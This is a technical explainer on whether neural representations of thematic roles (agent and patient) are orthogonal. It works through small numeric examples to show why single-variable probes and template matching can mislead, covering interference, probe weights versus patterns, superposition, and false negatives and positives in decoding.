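# Testing whether neural representations are orthogonal: single-variable probes and mixed-pattern models

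## Patterns, decoders and three ways two variables can share a space

Neural decoding means inferring what recorded activity in a brain or an artificial neural network carries information about, such as which picture a person is looking at or whether a model is reading French. Neuroscientists have done this with brain scans since the early 2000s, and researchers who study language models do much the same under the name of probing. They usually decode one variable at a time, but a brain region or network layer often carries several at once. The activity for two variables may lie in separate directions (orthogonal, in mathematical terms), or it may overlap. The accuracy of a single-variable decoder, meaning any method that leaves the other variables out of its model, is not enough to tell which. Lalisse and Smolensky (2021), in *Distributed neural encoding of binding to thematic roles*, proposed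 comparing such a decoder with a mixed-pattern model, which includes both variables, to see whether the mixed-pattern model decodes better.

### Who did what to whom

"The dog chased the cat" and "the cat chased the dog" contain the same words but describe different events. To distinguish them, a system has to record which animal did the chasing, as well as the presence of a dog, a cat and a chase. Linguists describe this with roles. A role is a position in an event, and a filler is whatever occupies it. In the first sentence, the dog fills the agent role (who did it) and the cat fills the patient role (to whom it was done). Roles are different from word positions, since the dog is still the agent in "the cat was chased by the dog".

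Suppose an experimenter measures some activity while a person reads the first sentence. Each measured channel is a unit. Depending on the experiment, a unit may be a neuron, a voxel (a small volume in a brain scan) or one dimension of a network's activations. With n units the measurement is a list of n numbers, a vector. Write y for it. The simplest account that keeps the roles apart is a sum:

y = aᵢ + pⱼ + ε

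The first term, aᵢ, is the pattern for agent i, the vector of activity that this agent adds across the n units. The second, pⱼ, is the pattern for patient j. The last, ε, is noise, meaning everything else that affected the measurement on that occasion. So the first sentence produces a(dog) + p(cat) + ε and the second produces a(cat) + p(dog) + ε. Lalisse and Smolensky use this equation for brain images of people reading such sentences. They leave out the verb because they want to decode only the two nouns.

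This scheme depends on a(dog) and p(dog) being different vectors. If each animal added the same pattern whatever its role, both sentences would produce dog + cat, because the order of addition doesn't matter. Wattenberg and Viégas (2024), in *Relational Composition in Neural Networks*, give the example of a duck and a capybara, whose vectors have the same sum whichever animal is sitting on the other. They also describe a remedy that several research groups have proposed under different names, which is to transform each filler by a matrix specific to its role before adding, so that x in the first role and z in the second give Ax + Bz. Brains may do something comparable. Wang, Cherkassky and colleagues (2016), in *Identifying thematic roles from neural representations measured by functional magnetic resonance imaging*, showed people short videos of one character acting on another, and found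 that the brain activity for a character such as a rabbit differed identifiably depending on whether it was punching or being punched.

The sum is still a fairly strong assumption. It requires a dog in the agent role to contribute the same pattern to the neural activity whether it is chasing a cat or a girl. The sum also doesn't determine the individual patterns when the data always contain one agent and one patient, because adding any fixed vector to every agent pattern and subtracting it from every patient pattern leaves each predicted sum unchanged. This is one reason the angle between two codes is harder to measure than to define. Lalisse and Smolensky encounter this problem in their fitting, and they treat their estimates as predictions for whole events, not as patterns for single roles.

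### Inner products and angles

To compare two patterns, multiply them unit by unit and add up the results. The total is their inner product:

u · v = u₁v₁ + u₂v₂ + … + uₙvₙ

The inner product of (2, 1) and (3, −1), for example, is 2 × 3 + 1 × (−1) = 5. A vector's inner product with itself is the square of its length. Dividing the inner product of two vectors by the product of their lengths gives the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 when they point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions. Two vectors are orthogonal when their inner product is zero. In a plane, this means they meet at an ordinary right angle, and the same calculation applies to patterns across ten thousand voxels, even though we can't picture the angle.

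The inner product is also the simplest tool for getting one pattern back out of a sum. Let a be the pattern of some candidate agent, and take its inner product with the measurement:

a · y = a · aᵢ + a · pⱼ + a · ε

The first term on the right carries the signal, since it compares the candidate with the actual agent. The second term, the inner product between the candidate and the patient's pattern, is interference because only the agent is being decoded. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses the same split for artificial networks and labels the parts signal, cross-talk and residual. Interference is zero for every candidate and every patient if and only if all the agent patterns are orthogonal to all the patient patterns.

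Interference is often a defect, but when two variables are correlated in the data, overlap between their patterns can add to the signal. Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026), in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, trained small networks to compress and then reconstruct lists of the words that occur near each other in text. The networks used overlapping directions for words that tend to occur together, so the presence of "December" contributed to the reconstruction of "Christmas".

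### Disjoint, orthogonal and non-orthogonal codes

Two units and one pattern per role are enough to separate the three cases.

| Agent pattern | Patient pattern | Shared units | Inner product | Angle | Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | (0, 1) | none | 0 | 90° | disjoint, hence also orthogonal |
| (1, 1) | (1, −1) | both | 0 | 90° | orthogonal, not disjoint |
| (1, 0) | (0.6, 0.8) | the first | 0.6 | about 53° | non-orthogonal |

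In the first row, the agent drives only the first unit and the patient drives only the second. This is a disjoint code, meaning that the two variables use different units. Steven Frankland and Joshua Greene described something similar in 2015. They reported neighbouring brain regions for agents and patients and compared them to the data registers of a computer.

People tend to forget the second row, where the agent raises both units and the patient raises the first and lowers the second. Each unit responds to both variables, yet the inner product of the two patterns is 1 − 1 = 0, and the variables can be read separately. Adding the units cancels the patient, and subtracting the second from the first cancels the agent. In the third row, reading the agent with its own pattern means looking at the first unit alone, and the patient adds 0.6 to that unit.

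Real variables have more than one value. Four nouns, for example, give four agent patterns and four patient patterns, which make sixteen agent-patient pairs. A code is orthogonal if every pattern of one variable has zero inner product with every pattern of the other, so all sixteen inner products must be zero. The angles between the agent patterns themselves do not matter. Orthogonality is therefore all-or-nothing, while overlap comes in degrees. Agent and patient patterns that meet at 89° are non-orthogonal, as are those that meet at 20°, but the practical consequences are very different.

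Four units suffice to encode both example sentences orthogonally with no unit reserved for either role:

a(dog) = (1, 1, 0, 0)  a(cat) = (0, 0, 1, 1)
p(dog) = (1, −1, 0, 0)  p(cat) = (0, 0, 1, −1)

Without noise, "the dog chased the cat" gives (1, 1, 1, −1) and "the cat chased the dog" gives (1, −1, 1, 1). The inner product of the first vector is 2 with a(dog) and p(cat), and 0 with a(cat) and p(dog). The sum therefore preserves both who chased and who was chased, and each can be read out without interference from the other.

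A disjoint code is always orthogonal, because every term in the inner product has a zero factor, so a non-orthogonal code must share at least one unit between the two variables. But an orthogonal code need not be disjoint, as the second row of the table shows with patterns that share units and are still orthogonal. Lalisse and Smolensky state their two rival hypotheses as disjoint units against shared units, but the derivation behind their test separates orthogonal patterns from non-orthogonal ones. An orthogonal code with shared units therefore belongs to the shared-units hypothesis, but the derivation groups it with disjoint codes. Evidence of non-orthogonal patterns would count against disjoint units, but failing to find such evidence would support disjoint units less strongly, because the code could still be orthogonal with shared units.

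### Where the summed patterns come from

The idea of representing a structured event as a sum of role-and-filler patterns goes back to *Tensor Product Variable Binding and the Representation of Symbolic Structures* (Smolensky, 1990). Smolensky began the work in response to Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn's argument that neural networks could not represent structured thoughts adequately. He gives each filler a vector f and each role a vector r, and binds them by multiplying every component of f by every component of r. The result, the tensor product f ⊗ r, is a pattern over a grid of units. The sum of these patterns represents the whole structure.

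The four-unit patterns above are tensor products of filler vectors, (1, 0) for dog and (0, 1) for cat, and role vectors, (1, 1) for agent and (1, −1) for patient. If the role vectors are instead (1, 0) and (0, 1), each role has its own pool of units. This is the disjoint case, which Smolensky observes was used in one form or another by most neural-network models of his day. Role vectors of (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8) give a non-orthogonal code. The inner product of two bindings equals the inner product of their fillers times the inner product of their roles, so in this code a(dog) and p(dog) have an inner product of 0.6, while a(dog) and p(cat) are orthogonal.

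Smolensky also worked out the cost of overlapping roles. If one reads the filler of role i by using that role's own vector, the answer contains the right filler plus a share of every other one. He calls the share that leaks in from role j its intrusion:

(rⱼ · rᵢ) / |rᵢ|² = cos θ × |rⱼ| / |rᵢ|

Here θ is the angle between the two role vectors and the bars denote length. The intrusion is zero when the roles are orthogonal and 0.6 for the pair (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8). But a second theorem in the same paper shows that if the role vectors are linearly independent, meaning that none of them is a weighted sum of the others, some other set of readout vectors recovers every filler exactly. Non-orthogonal patterns may therefore interfere under one readout and be perfectly separable under another.

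### Two meanings of superposition

Smolensky uses "superposition" to mean summing the patterns for several variables in one activity vector. All three kinds of code involve it, even when the patterns are disjoint, although Lalisse and Smolensky call that case "superposition of a somewhat uninteresting kind".

Machine-learning researchers mostly use "superposition" more narrowly, to mean that a network represents more features than it has dimensions, where a feature is a property of the input with its own direction. A clearer name for this is feature superposition. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) showed that it can occur in tiny networks trained on artificial data. Some features must overlap, because a space of m dimensions has room for at most m mutually orthogonal directions. For instance, three equally spaced unit vectors in a plane meet at 120°, and each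 pair has an inner product of −0.5. Elhage and colleagues argue that networks can tolerate the overlap when features are sparse, because few are then active together and a nonlinear step can filter out the small amount of interference.

Prieto and colleagues define a set of features as being in superposition if each feature has a non-zero inner product with at least one other and some decoder can recover all of them to a chosen accuracy. Shi and colleagues point out that a set can meet these conditions even if it has fewer features than dimensions.

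Neither sense determines whether the patterns for agents and patients are orthogonal. The patterns add up either way. A layer could also hold far more features than dimensions, with a lot of overlap among them, while these two variables remain at right angles.

Many neurons in artificial networks are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated things, but this does not show that the directions for those things overlap. Shi and colleagues give a simple example. If two features are placed on two neurons, one each, and then rotated by 45°, both neurons respond to both features. Rotation preserves inner products, so the directions are still orthogonal and no information is lost. Olah (2023), in *Distributed Representations*, sets such codes aside as a trivial case for the same reason. The forum post *Superposition is not "just" neuron polysemanticity* adds an example from training,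 in which a network with four neurons learned to multiply two numbers, x and y. The natural solution uses x + y and x − y, so a neuron may fire when either number is large, even though four neurons are available for only two quantities. Finding the angle between two directions requires comparing whole patterns across units, not just listing what each unit responds to.

### Reading variables out of activity

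An encoding model predicts activity from a variable, while a decoding model predicts the variable from activity. For example, given that the dog is the agent, an encoding model predicts the units' activity. The additive equation is an encoding model. Kriegeskorte and Douglas (2018), in *Interpreting encoding and decoding models*, give the standard account of both types for neuroscience, and *Multilevel Interpretability Of Artificial Neural Networks* (2024) places the probes used in AI research in the same family of decoding models.

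The most common decoder is a trained linear probe, a linear classifier whose weights are fitted to separate the values of a variable. Kriegeskorte and Douglas describe one that distinguishes pictures of cats from pictures of dogs. It multiplies each voxel's response by a weight, sums the results and compares the total with a threshold. Fitting chooses the weights that best separate the two classes, and these need not resemble the pattern that either class adds to the activity. In one of their illustrations, two voxels have correlated noise and only the first carries information about the class. The probe still gives the second a substantial negative weight, because subtracting its response cancels noise in the first.

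Template matching instead starts from an encoding model, generates a predicted pattern for each candidate value, and picks the candidate whose prediction best matches the observation. Lalisse and Smolensky decode this way, measuring the match with the Pearson correlation, which is the cosine of the angle between two vectors after subtracting each vector's own mean. When their model includes only agents, the template for the dog is in effect the average of all the training images in which a dog was the agent, whoever the patient was.

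Both kinds of decoder need to be tested on held-out data, meaning observations that were not used to fit them. A probe has one weight per unit and can fit noise in its training data, so it may score highly there even when the activity contains no information about the variable. Accuracy on held-out data is compared with chance, the accuracy expected from guessing, which is 25% for four equally frequent nouns.

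The meaning of an above-chance score depends on which data the experimenter held out. Suppose a probe is trained on responses to one picture of a cat and one of a dog, then succeeds on new responses to the same two pictures. Kriegeskorte and Douglas note that this would work even with signals from the retina, which responds differently to any two distinct images but does not represent the category "cat". To claim that a region separates cats from dogs, experimenters have to test the probe on animals that were not in its training data. Lalisse and Smolensky fitted their models on sentences with four of the experiment's five verbs and tested them on sentences with the fifth, so whatever the models had learned about a dog as agent had to carry over from chasing and scratching to, say, blocking.

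Success on such a test shows that the information is present in a form the decoder can use, but it is much weaker evidence about how the code is built. Olah gives the example of a code with a separate neuron for each combination of colour and shape. A linear probe for "red" will do very well on this code by adding up the neurons for red circles, red squares and so on. Yet Olah would not say that the code has a "red" feature, and its activity is not the sum of a colour pattern and a shape pattern. A researcher could therefore decode both variables perfectly even though the additive model does not apply.

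## Why decoding accuracy does not reveal the angle between two codes

Even if the additive model holds, the accuracy of a trained linear probe doesn't determine the angle between the patterns. Accuracy rises with signal strength and falls with overlap, so a strong signal in an overlapping code can give the same accuracy as a weaker signal in an orthogonal one.

### The same accuracy from different angles

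Suppose two units encode a target variable with two values, such as whether the agent is a dog or a cat. The target adds s × u to their activity, where u = (1, 0) and s is +1 for one value and −1 for the other. Its two patterns are u and −u, each with a length, or amplitude, of 1. A second variable adds t × v, where v = (0.6, 0.8) and t is independent of s and varies over a much wider range. The directions u and v come from the non-orthogonal row of the earlier table and are about 53° apart. Each unit also has its own normally distributed noise, with a standard deviation of 0.5.

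A linear probe with weights w guesses the target from the sign of:

w · y = s (w · u) + t (w · v) + w · ε

If w has length 1, the noise term has a standard deviation of 0.5 whichever way w points. The second variable is a bigger problem, because t is so large that even a small value of w · v would outweigh the target. The best probe therefore makes w · v zero. In the plane, only w = (0.8, −0.6) and its reverse do this. The probe discards everything along v, including part of u, and keeps the part of u at right angles to v. That part has length 0.8, which is the inner product of w and u. Template matching cannot adjust its weights in this way and may miss a variable altogether.

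The probe errs when noise pushes its output across zero. As the second variable gets stronger, the accuracy approaches Φ(0.8/0.5), or about 94.5%, where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below x. An orthogonal code also gives an accuracy of Φ(0.8/0.5) if the target has an amplitude of only 0.8 along (1, 0) and the second variable lies along (0, 1), because the best probe then reads only the first unit, which the second variable does not affect.

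For a target of amplitude A, an angle θ between the two directions and noise of standard deviation σ, the limit is:

accuracy = Φ(A sin θ / σ)

All of the following codes give 94.5%:

| Amplitude | Angle | Noise |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 90° | 0.5 |
| 1 | 53° | 0.5 |
| 1.6 | 30° | 0.5 |
| 4.6 | 10° | 0.5 |
| 1 | 90° | 0.625 |

With the amplitude fixed at 1 and the noise at 0.5, accuracy falls from 97.7% at an angle of 90° to 84.1% at 30° and 63.6% at 10°. But an experimenter who knows only the accuracy can't tell a small angle from a weak signal. Since sin θ is at most 1, a score of 94.5% shows that the amplitude is at least 1.6 times the noise, but it puts no useful limit on the angle.

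A second variable of moderate strength lowers accuracy slightly, because its strength is another unknown. If t is normally distributed with standard deviation τ, the best probe picks up a little of v in order to pick up more of u, and sin²θ in the formula becomes 1 − cos²θ × τ²/(τ² + σ²). In the example, τ = 1 gives 95.4%. When there are several other strong variables, the probe has to be orthogonal to all of their directions, so θ becomes the angle between u and the space those directions span. The target remains readable as long as u is not a weighted sum of the other directions, which is Smolensky's condition of linear independence.

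### Holding the second variable constant

Repeating the experiment with the second variable fixed might separate amplitude from angle. Changes in the second variable would no longer interfere with the probe, so it could use all of u, and its accuracy in the example would rise to Φ(1/0.5), or 97.7%. For the orthogonal code of amplitude 0.8, accuracy would stay at 94.5%. If the noise is independent and equally large in every unit, the angle can also be calculated from the two accuracies. They equal Φ(1.6) and Φ(2), and 1.6 divided by 2 is 0.8, the sine of 53°.

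Correlated noise can produce the same pair of accuracies in an orthogonal code. In a two-unit example, the target lies along (1, 0) with amplitude 1, the second variable lies along (0, 1), and each unit has noise with a standard deviation of 0.625 and a correlation of −0.6 between the two. When the second variable varies widely, the probe gives the second unit no weight, and its accuracy is Φ(1/0.625), or 94.5%. Holding the second variable constant lets the probe use the second unit to cancel some of the noise in the first, which raises its accuracy to 97.7%.

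This orthogonal code is the original one after a change of coordinates, in which y₁ − 0.75y₂ replaces the first unit and 1.25y₂ replaces the second. More generally, an invertible linear transformation of the units can make any two non-parallel directions orthogonal. It leaves the accuracy of the best linear probe unchanged, because new weights can undo it. An experimenter therefore cannot determine the angle from any number of linear-probe accuracies without also knowing something about the noise.

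### Probe weights are not patterns

Training one probe per variable also gives two weight vectors, but the angle between them can differ from the angle between the codes. Studies of language models have reported correlations between such weight vectors. In the example, with very little noise, the probe for the target is orthogonal to v and points along (0.8, −0.6), while the probe for the second variable is orthogonal to u and points along (0, 1). The cosine between the probes is therefore −0.6, although the cosine between the patterns is +0.6.

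The general rule for a probe fitted by least squares is that, up to scale,

w = Σ⁻¹a

where a is the variable's pattern and Σ is the covariance matrix of the units, which records how much each unit varies and how each pair of units varies together. The matrix includes the noise and every other variable, so the weights depend on all of them. If the two variables in the example vary equally, with standard deviations of 1, changing the noise alone has this effect:

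| Noise in each unit | Cosine between weights | Cosine between patterns |
|---|---|---|
| almost none | −0.60 | 0.60 |
| 0.5 | −0.34 | 0.60 |
| 0.89 | 0 | 0.60 |
| 2 | 0.42 | 0.60 |
| very large | 0.60 | 0.60 |

At a noise level of about 0.89, the two probes are exactly orthogonal even though the patterns are 53° apart. Orthogonal patterns can also produce probes that are not orthogonal. In the orthogonal code with correlated noise, the cosine between the probe weights is 0.33.

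Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013), in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*, made this distinction familiar to neuroscientists. They call the weights "filters". A filter has to amplify the signal and suppress everything else, including the activity of all brain processes not under study. Their simplest example works like Kriegeskorte and Douglas's two voxels. One channel records the signal plus a strong distractor, such as a heartbeat, and the other records only the heartbeat, so the best weights are (1, −1). Decoding is perfect even though the signal's pattern, (1, 0), and the heartbeat's pattern, (1, 1), are 45° apart.

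To get from weights back to a pattern, Haufe and colleagues multiply by the covariance matrix, which undoes the inverse in the rule above:

a ∝ Σw

They tested the conversion on simulated data from 64 channels, where the pattern of a signal overlapped with that of a much stronger distractor in one corner of the grid. Over 100 simulated datasets, the converted patterns correlated with the true signal pattern at 0.96 to 0.99. The raw weights correlated with it at only 0.44 to 0.76, depending on how the fitting penalised large weights, and they were consistently large in another corner that contained the distractor but no signal.

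Penalties that force most weights to zero do not solve the problem. Haufe and colleagues point out that a sparse set of weights may extract a signal present in many channels, and that a dense set may extract one present in a single channel. Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, probed language models for more than 100 features, one at a time, while limiting how many neurons each probe could use. Such a probe can identify a small group of neurons that is enough to detect a feature. But even if the probes for two features use different neurons, the features' patterns may still share many others, so the codes may not be disjoint. Gurnee and colleagues also warn that when a probe catches most true cases but raises many false alarms, the chosen neurons may respond to several unrelated features, or the model may represent a broader feature than the one the researchers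 were looking for.

Probe weights and patterns also differ greatly in language models. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) compares them for 150 probes, covering 25 tasks and three layers in each of two models. The median cosine between a probe's weights and its pattern was 0.30 for LLaMA 3.1 8B and 0.23 for Qwen 2.5 7B. The patterns were nearly parallel to the difference between the two classes' average activations, with a median cosine of 0.99. The weights also changed more than the patterns when the training questions changed. Among five versions of each probe, the least similar pair of weight vectors had a median cosine of 0.82 or 0.84, depending on the model, compared with 0.99 for the patterns.

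The mathematics predicts that near-coincidence. Haufe and colleagues prove that, for a least-squares probe of one variable, the converted pattern is proportional to each unit's covariance with the target. With two classes, that covariance is proportional to the difference between the class averages. A researcher can therefore compute the pattern's direction without a probe, and the probe's accuracy adds no information about that direction beyond what the averages provide.

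Even correctly converted patterns can give the wrong angle if the variables are correlated in the data. If dogs tend to appear as agents when cats appear as patients, the average activity for dog agents will include some of the pattern for cat patients. Suppose two variables have orthogonal patterns u and v of equal length, and their values have equal variance and a correlation of ρ. The converted patterns are then proportional to u + ρv and v + ρu, and the cosine between them is 2ρ/(1 + ρ²). A correlation of 0.3 gives a cosine of 0.55, even though u and v are at right angles. Experimenters can avoid this by using every combination of values equally often, but this is usually impossible with natural text.

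Measuring angles also requires keeping the signs of the pattern's entries. *Spatiotemporal Decoding of Explore-Exploit Decisions in the Human Brain*, a study of magnetic recordings from the brain, uses Haufe and colleagues' conversion and then takes absolute values, because arbitrary choices such as how the classes are labelled can affect the sign. This is reasonable for finding where a signal is strong, but it doesn't work for measuring angles, because it makes the orthogonal patterns (1, 1) and (1, −1) identical.

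### Linear and non-linear superposition

In recent machine-learning work, Prieto and colleagues treat overlap and readability as separate conditions. They define features as being in superposition when their directions overlap and a decoder can recover them. They measure recovery with R², which is 1 when the decoder reproduces a feature's values exactly and 0 when it does no better than always guessing their average. A feature is in "linear superposition" if some linear decoder reaches an R² of at least 1 − ε, where ε is a tolerance the researcher chooses, and in "non-linear superposition" if only a non-linear decoder does.

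In the two-unit example without noise, a linear decoder recovers both variables with an R² of 1 at any angle other than 0° or 180°. The variables are therefore in linear superposition at both 89° and 20°. A high R² shows only that the features can be recovered, so their overlap has to be measured separately. Prieto and colleagues could check the overlap directly because they knew which direction represented each feature in their networks.

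The features were the 10,000 most frequent words in a large collection of Wikipedia text, not counting very common words such as prepositions. Each of the about 1.6 million training samples recorded which of these words appeared in a block of 20 lines or paragraphs. The network compressed each sample and reconstructed it, setting negative outputs to zero. A linear decoder reached an R² of 0.98 for the twelve months, although no two months had orthogonal directions. The months lay roughly in a circle, in calendar order, because neighbouring months tend to occur in the same passages.

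Correlations between words are what make this arrangement useful. The network's reconstruction of word i, before the final step that removes negative values, is the sum of two parts (plus a constant):

|wᵢ|² fᵢ + Σⱼ (wᵢ · wⱼ) fⱼ

Here fᵢ is the word's true value, wᵢ is its direction, and the sum runs over all the other words. The first part is the signal and the second is interference. Prieto and colleagues show that if the data vary in no more directions than the compressed vector has dimensions, the best linear network makes the interference equal to (1 − |wᵢ|²) fᵢ after the averages are subtracted. A word with |wᵢ|² = 0.3 would then get 70% of its reconstruction from other words. Real text only approximates this condition, but the effect was easy to see. The network could barely reconstruct "Beatles" when no other word was present, yet the R² for the word on real samples was above 0.5.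 The surrounding words improved the reconstruction in 81% of the samples that contained the word.

The overlapping arrangement was most prominent when the compressed vector was short or when training penalised large weights, and groups of words became closer to orthogonal as the vector grew. Within a single network with an 800-dimensional vector, Prieto and colleagues found the 522 most frequent words in linear superposition and 4,073 others in non-linear superposition, using a lenient threshold of 0.5. These are small networks with word lists as input, so we can infer little about language models from the proportions. But the results do show that a high linear score does not imply orthogonal directions. They also show that correlation between variables can raise a score. The formula Φ(A sin θ / σ) assumes independent variables, and when the variables are correlated, a probe may do better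 by using the other variable's pattern than by avoiding it.

A low linear score does not reveal the angle either. Shi and colleagues consider a case where two features share a single dimension and point in opposite directions, so the activity is f₁ − f₂. Each feature is 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise. No linear decoder can exceed an R² of 0.5 for either feature, however rare the features are. A decoder that takes the positive part of the activity as the first feature and the negative part as the second makes mistakes only when both are present, and its R² is 1 − p/(1 − p). At p = 0.05 this is about 0.95. Someone who tried only linear probes might conclude that the network represented the features poorly.

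Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, make the same distinction for language models by giving each feature a representation vector, which is its pattern, and a separate probe vector. Accurate linear reading requires each feature's probe to be nearly orthogonal to the other features' representation vectors, but those vectors need not be orthogonal to one another. They also construct codes in which different features have highly correlated representation vectors and highly correlated probes, while each feature's own probe and representation vector are almost orthogonal. If at most k features are active at once, the number of dimensions needed for linear reading grows roughly with k², whereas for a suitable non-linear decoder it grows roughly in proportion to k.

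### When a good probe is enough

A good probe is enough for researchers who only need to read out a variable. Haufe and colleagues give the example of a brain-computer interface for a paralysed patient, which has to identify the patient's mental state accurately but does not need interpretable weights. Much the same is true of a monitor that checks a language model's activations for some property. The argument can also extend to the network itself, since the next layer can learn weights that avoid a competing variable, just as a probe does. If the layer learns such weights, the only effect of the overlap is a weaker signal.

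Decoding accuracy is not enough when the claim is about how the variables are arranged. Haufe and colleagues contrast a brain-computer interface with a surgeon, who could remove the wrong tissue by relying on a classifier's weights to decide where to cut. The accuracy of a decoder restricted to one region is safer to interpret, but they note that it shows only that the information is somewhere in that region. A probe for agents might score 94.5% whether agents and patients had separate registers in the brain, as in Frankland and Greene's comparison, or used the same units and overlapped heavily. Shi and colleagues treat the claim that a decoder can recover a feature as separate from the claim that the feature's direction has been identified, and hold that each needs its own evidence.

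The angle between two codes also affects whether a probe stays accurate when the other variable changes, which a single accuracy score does not measure. In the two-unit example, a probe trained for the target while the second variable is constant learns to read along u and reaches 97.7% accuracy. When the second variable starts to vary widely, 0.6 × t is added to the probe's output and its accuracy falls towards chance. If the code were orthogonal with independent noise, the same probe's accuracy would not change.

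Editing the activity shows the difference more clearly. *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems* (2025) distinguishes two meanings of a feature's "direction" in a language model. One is the direction perpendicular to the boundary between the two classes, which is needed for prediction. The other is the direction in which to move the activity so that the model treats the feature as having the opposite value. In the example, changing the target from −1 to +1 means adding 2u, or (2, 0), which leaves the second variable unchanged. Getting the same change in the probe's output by moving along its weights means adding (1.28, −0.96). This equals 2u − 1.2v, so it also lowers the second variable by 1.2.

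Better prediction can make this problem worse. *Pretty Linear Liars* (2026) argues that least-squares probes fitted without a penalty on large weights tend to find directions that fail in interventions. Its analysis uses the principal directions of the activations, which are uncorrelated with one another, so the probe's weight on each direction is that direction's covariance with the target divided by its variance. A direction along which the activations hardly vary can therefore receive a large weight from a small covariance.

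## False negatives and false positives when one variable is left out

A decoder that models only one variable can fail to find it in a region that encodes it, or decode it from a region that doesn't. Both errors are caused by the variable left out of the model, as a few small noise-free examples show.

### A strong patient can hide the agent

Suppose a region encodes both roles, and each role has two possible fillers. The agent adds u or −u to the activity and the patient adds 3v or −3v, where u = (1, 0) and v = (0.6, 0.8) are the overlapping directions from before. Four events are possible:

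| Agent | Patient | Activity | Inner product with u | Inner product with v |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| + | + | (2.8, 2.4) | 2.8 | 3.6 |
| + | − | (−0.8, −2.4) | −0.8 | −2.4 |
| − | + | (0.8, 2.4) | 0.8 | 2.4 |
| − | − | (−2.8, −2.4) | −2.8 | −3.6 |

Template matching decodes the agent by first averaging the observations for each agent. The patient terms cancel, so the two templates are u and −u. The decoder outputs + when an observation's inner product with u is positive and − when it is negative. This is right for the first and last events and wrong for the two in between, so accuracy is at chance. The same method decodes the patient correctly every time, because the inner product with v always has the patient's sign. A researcher with these results would report that the region encodes patients but not agents, although the agent changes the activity in every event.

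In general, let the agent have amplitude A and the patient amplitude B, with an angle θ between their directions. The agent's contribution to the decoder's score is A or −A, and the patient's is B cos θ or −B cos θ. In half of the events the two have opposite signs, and the decoder gets all of these wrong if

B |cos θ| > A

In the example, 3 × 0.6 = 1.8, which is greater than 1, so the patient hides the agent. For patient decoding the amplitudes swap, and 1 × 0.6 is well below 3, so the agent does not hide the patient. A strong variable can hide a weak one even when they overlap very little. A patient three times as strong as the agent hides it at any angle below about 70°, and one ten times as strong hides it at any angle below about 84°.

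With noise, agent decoding fails gradually as the patient's amplitude grows. If each unit in the example has independent noise with a standard deviation of 0.5, decoding accuracy is 89% when the patient's amplitude is 1 and 53% when it is 3.

The error disappears if the two directions are orthogonal. With v = (0, 1), the four observations are (1, 3), (1, −3), (−1, 3) and (−1, −3), and the first unit identifies the agent in all four. Making the patient stronger has no effect, because cos θ is zero.

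Lalisse and Smolensky make this argument in words. They write that in a model that includes only agents, the systematic variation due to patients appears as noise. If that variation is small compared with the agent signal, it may do little harm. But the weaker variable may be undetectable against the variation from the stronger one, causing a false negative. They compare only the strengths of the signals, while the inequality shows that the angle also matters. They proposed their comparison because a mixed-pattern model can account for the patient's contribution.

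A trained linear probe would avoid this error, because the weights (0.8, −0.6) from the earlier example cancel the patient's contribution and identify every agent correctly. Accuracy on the same activity is therefore 50% or 100%, depending on the decoder.

In practice the two methods differ less than the simple two-unit example suggests. Before matching templates, Lalisse and Smolensky "whiten" their data, rescaling it so that the noise is equal and uncorrelated across voxels. They estimate the noise from whatever the model under test fails to explain. For an agent-only model this remainder includes the patients, so whitening shrinks the patients' direction along with the noise. In the two-unit example with noise of 0.5, this kind of whitening would raise template matching from 53% to about 95%. It would help less with real data, because the experimenter has to estimate the remainder across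 many voxels from a limited number of trials, but it still makes false negatives less likely.

### The patient can give away the agent

The opposite error can occur with any decoder. Suppose the sentences use four nouns (man, girl, dog and cat) but no sentence uses the same noun twice, which leaves twelve agent-patient pairs. Lalisse and Smolensky's data also have no sentence that repeats a noun, because the experiment left out sentences such as "the cat chased the cat".

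Now imagine a region that encodes only the patient. The four patient patterns have length 1 and are orthogonal to one another, and the agent has no effect on the activity. An agent decoder still builds a template for each agent by averaging the observations in which it occurred. When the dog was the agent, the patient was the man, the girl or the cat, so the dog's template is

t(dog) = [p(man) + p(girl) + p(cat)] / 3

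Suppose the decoder is tested on "the man chased the dog", where the activity is p(dog). Its inner product with t(dog) is 0, because p(dog) is the one pattern missing from that average. The templates for the man, the girl and the cat all contain p(dog), and each gives an inner product of 1/3, so the decoder rules out the dog and guesses among the other three. It is right one time in three, which is above the nominal chance level of one in four for four nouns.

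With n nouns the accuracy is 1/(n − 1) instead of 1/n. The difference is negligible for 20 nouns (5.3% against 5%) but large for two (100% against 50%). If all the sentences are about one dog and one cat, a region that encodes only patients lets a decoder identify every agent. Lalisse and Smolensky's derivation includes the same average over the other three patients. They treat its effect on the scores as roughly constant across candidates, arguing that the differences are small when there are many patient patterns, but their experiment had only four.

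Real brain data fall far below the 33% limit because the patient signal is weak, but the bias can still matter. Each agent's template equals a constant pattern minus one third of the same noun's patient pattern, so the decoder in effect chooses the noun that looks least like the patient. If the signal is weak and the templates are accurate, the spurious gain for agents is about a third of the genuine gain for patients. A region with 28% accuracy for patients would show about 26% for agents even if it did not encode agents. Lalisse and Smolensky took 25% as chance, and most of their effects were only 1 or 2 percentage points.

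### A region can encode the nouns without their roles

The error is larger in a region that encodes which two nouns occurred but not who did what. Any sentence about a dog and a cat then produces the pattern c(dog) + c(cat). The four noun patterns are again orthogonal, each with length 1.

The template for the dog as agent is now

t(dog) = c(dog) + [c(man) + c(girl) + c(cat)] / 3

For "the dog chased the cat", the inner product with this template is 1 + 1/3, or 4/3. The cat's template also gives 4/3, while the man's and the girl's each give 1/3 + 1/3, or 2/3. The true agent and the true patient therefore tie for first place, and the decoder picks the agent correctly half the time. The same is true for patients, so accuracy is 50% for both roles, against a nominal chance level of 25%. A researcher might report that the region encodes agents and patients, when it contains no information about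 roles.

The decoder's errors show this. In the noiseless case, whenever the decoder gets the agent wrong, it outputs the patient's noun. An ordinary failure to recognise the agent would spread the errors over all three wrong nouns.

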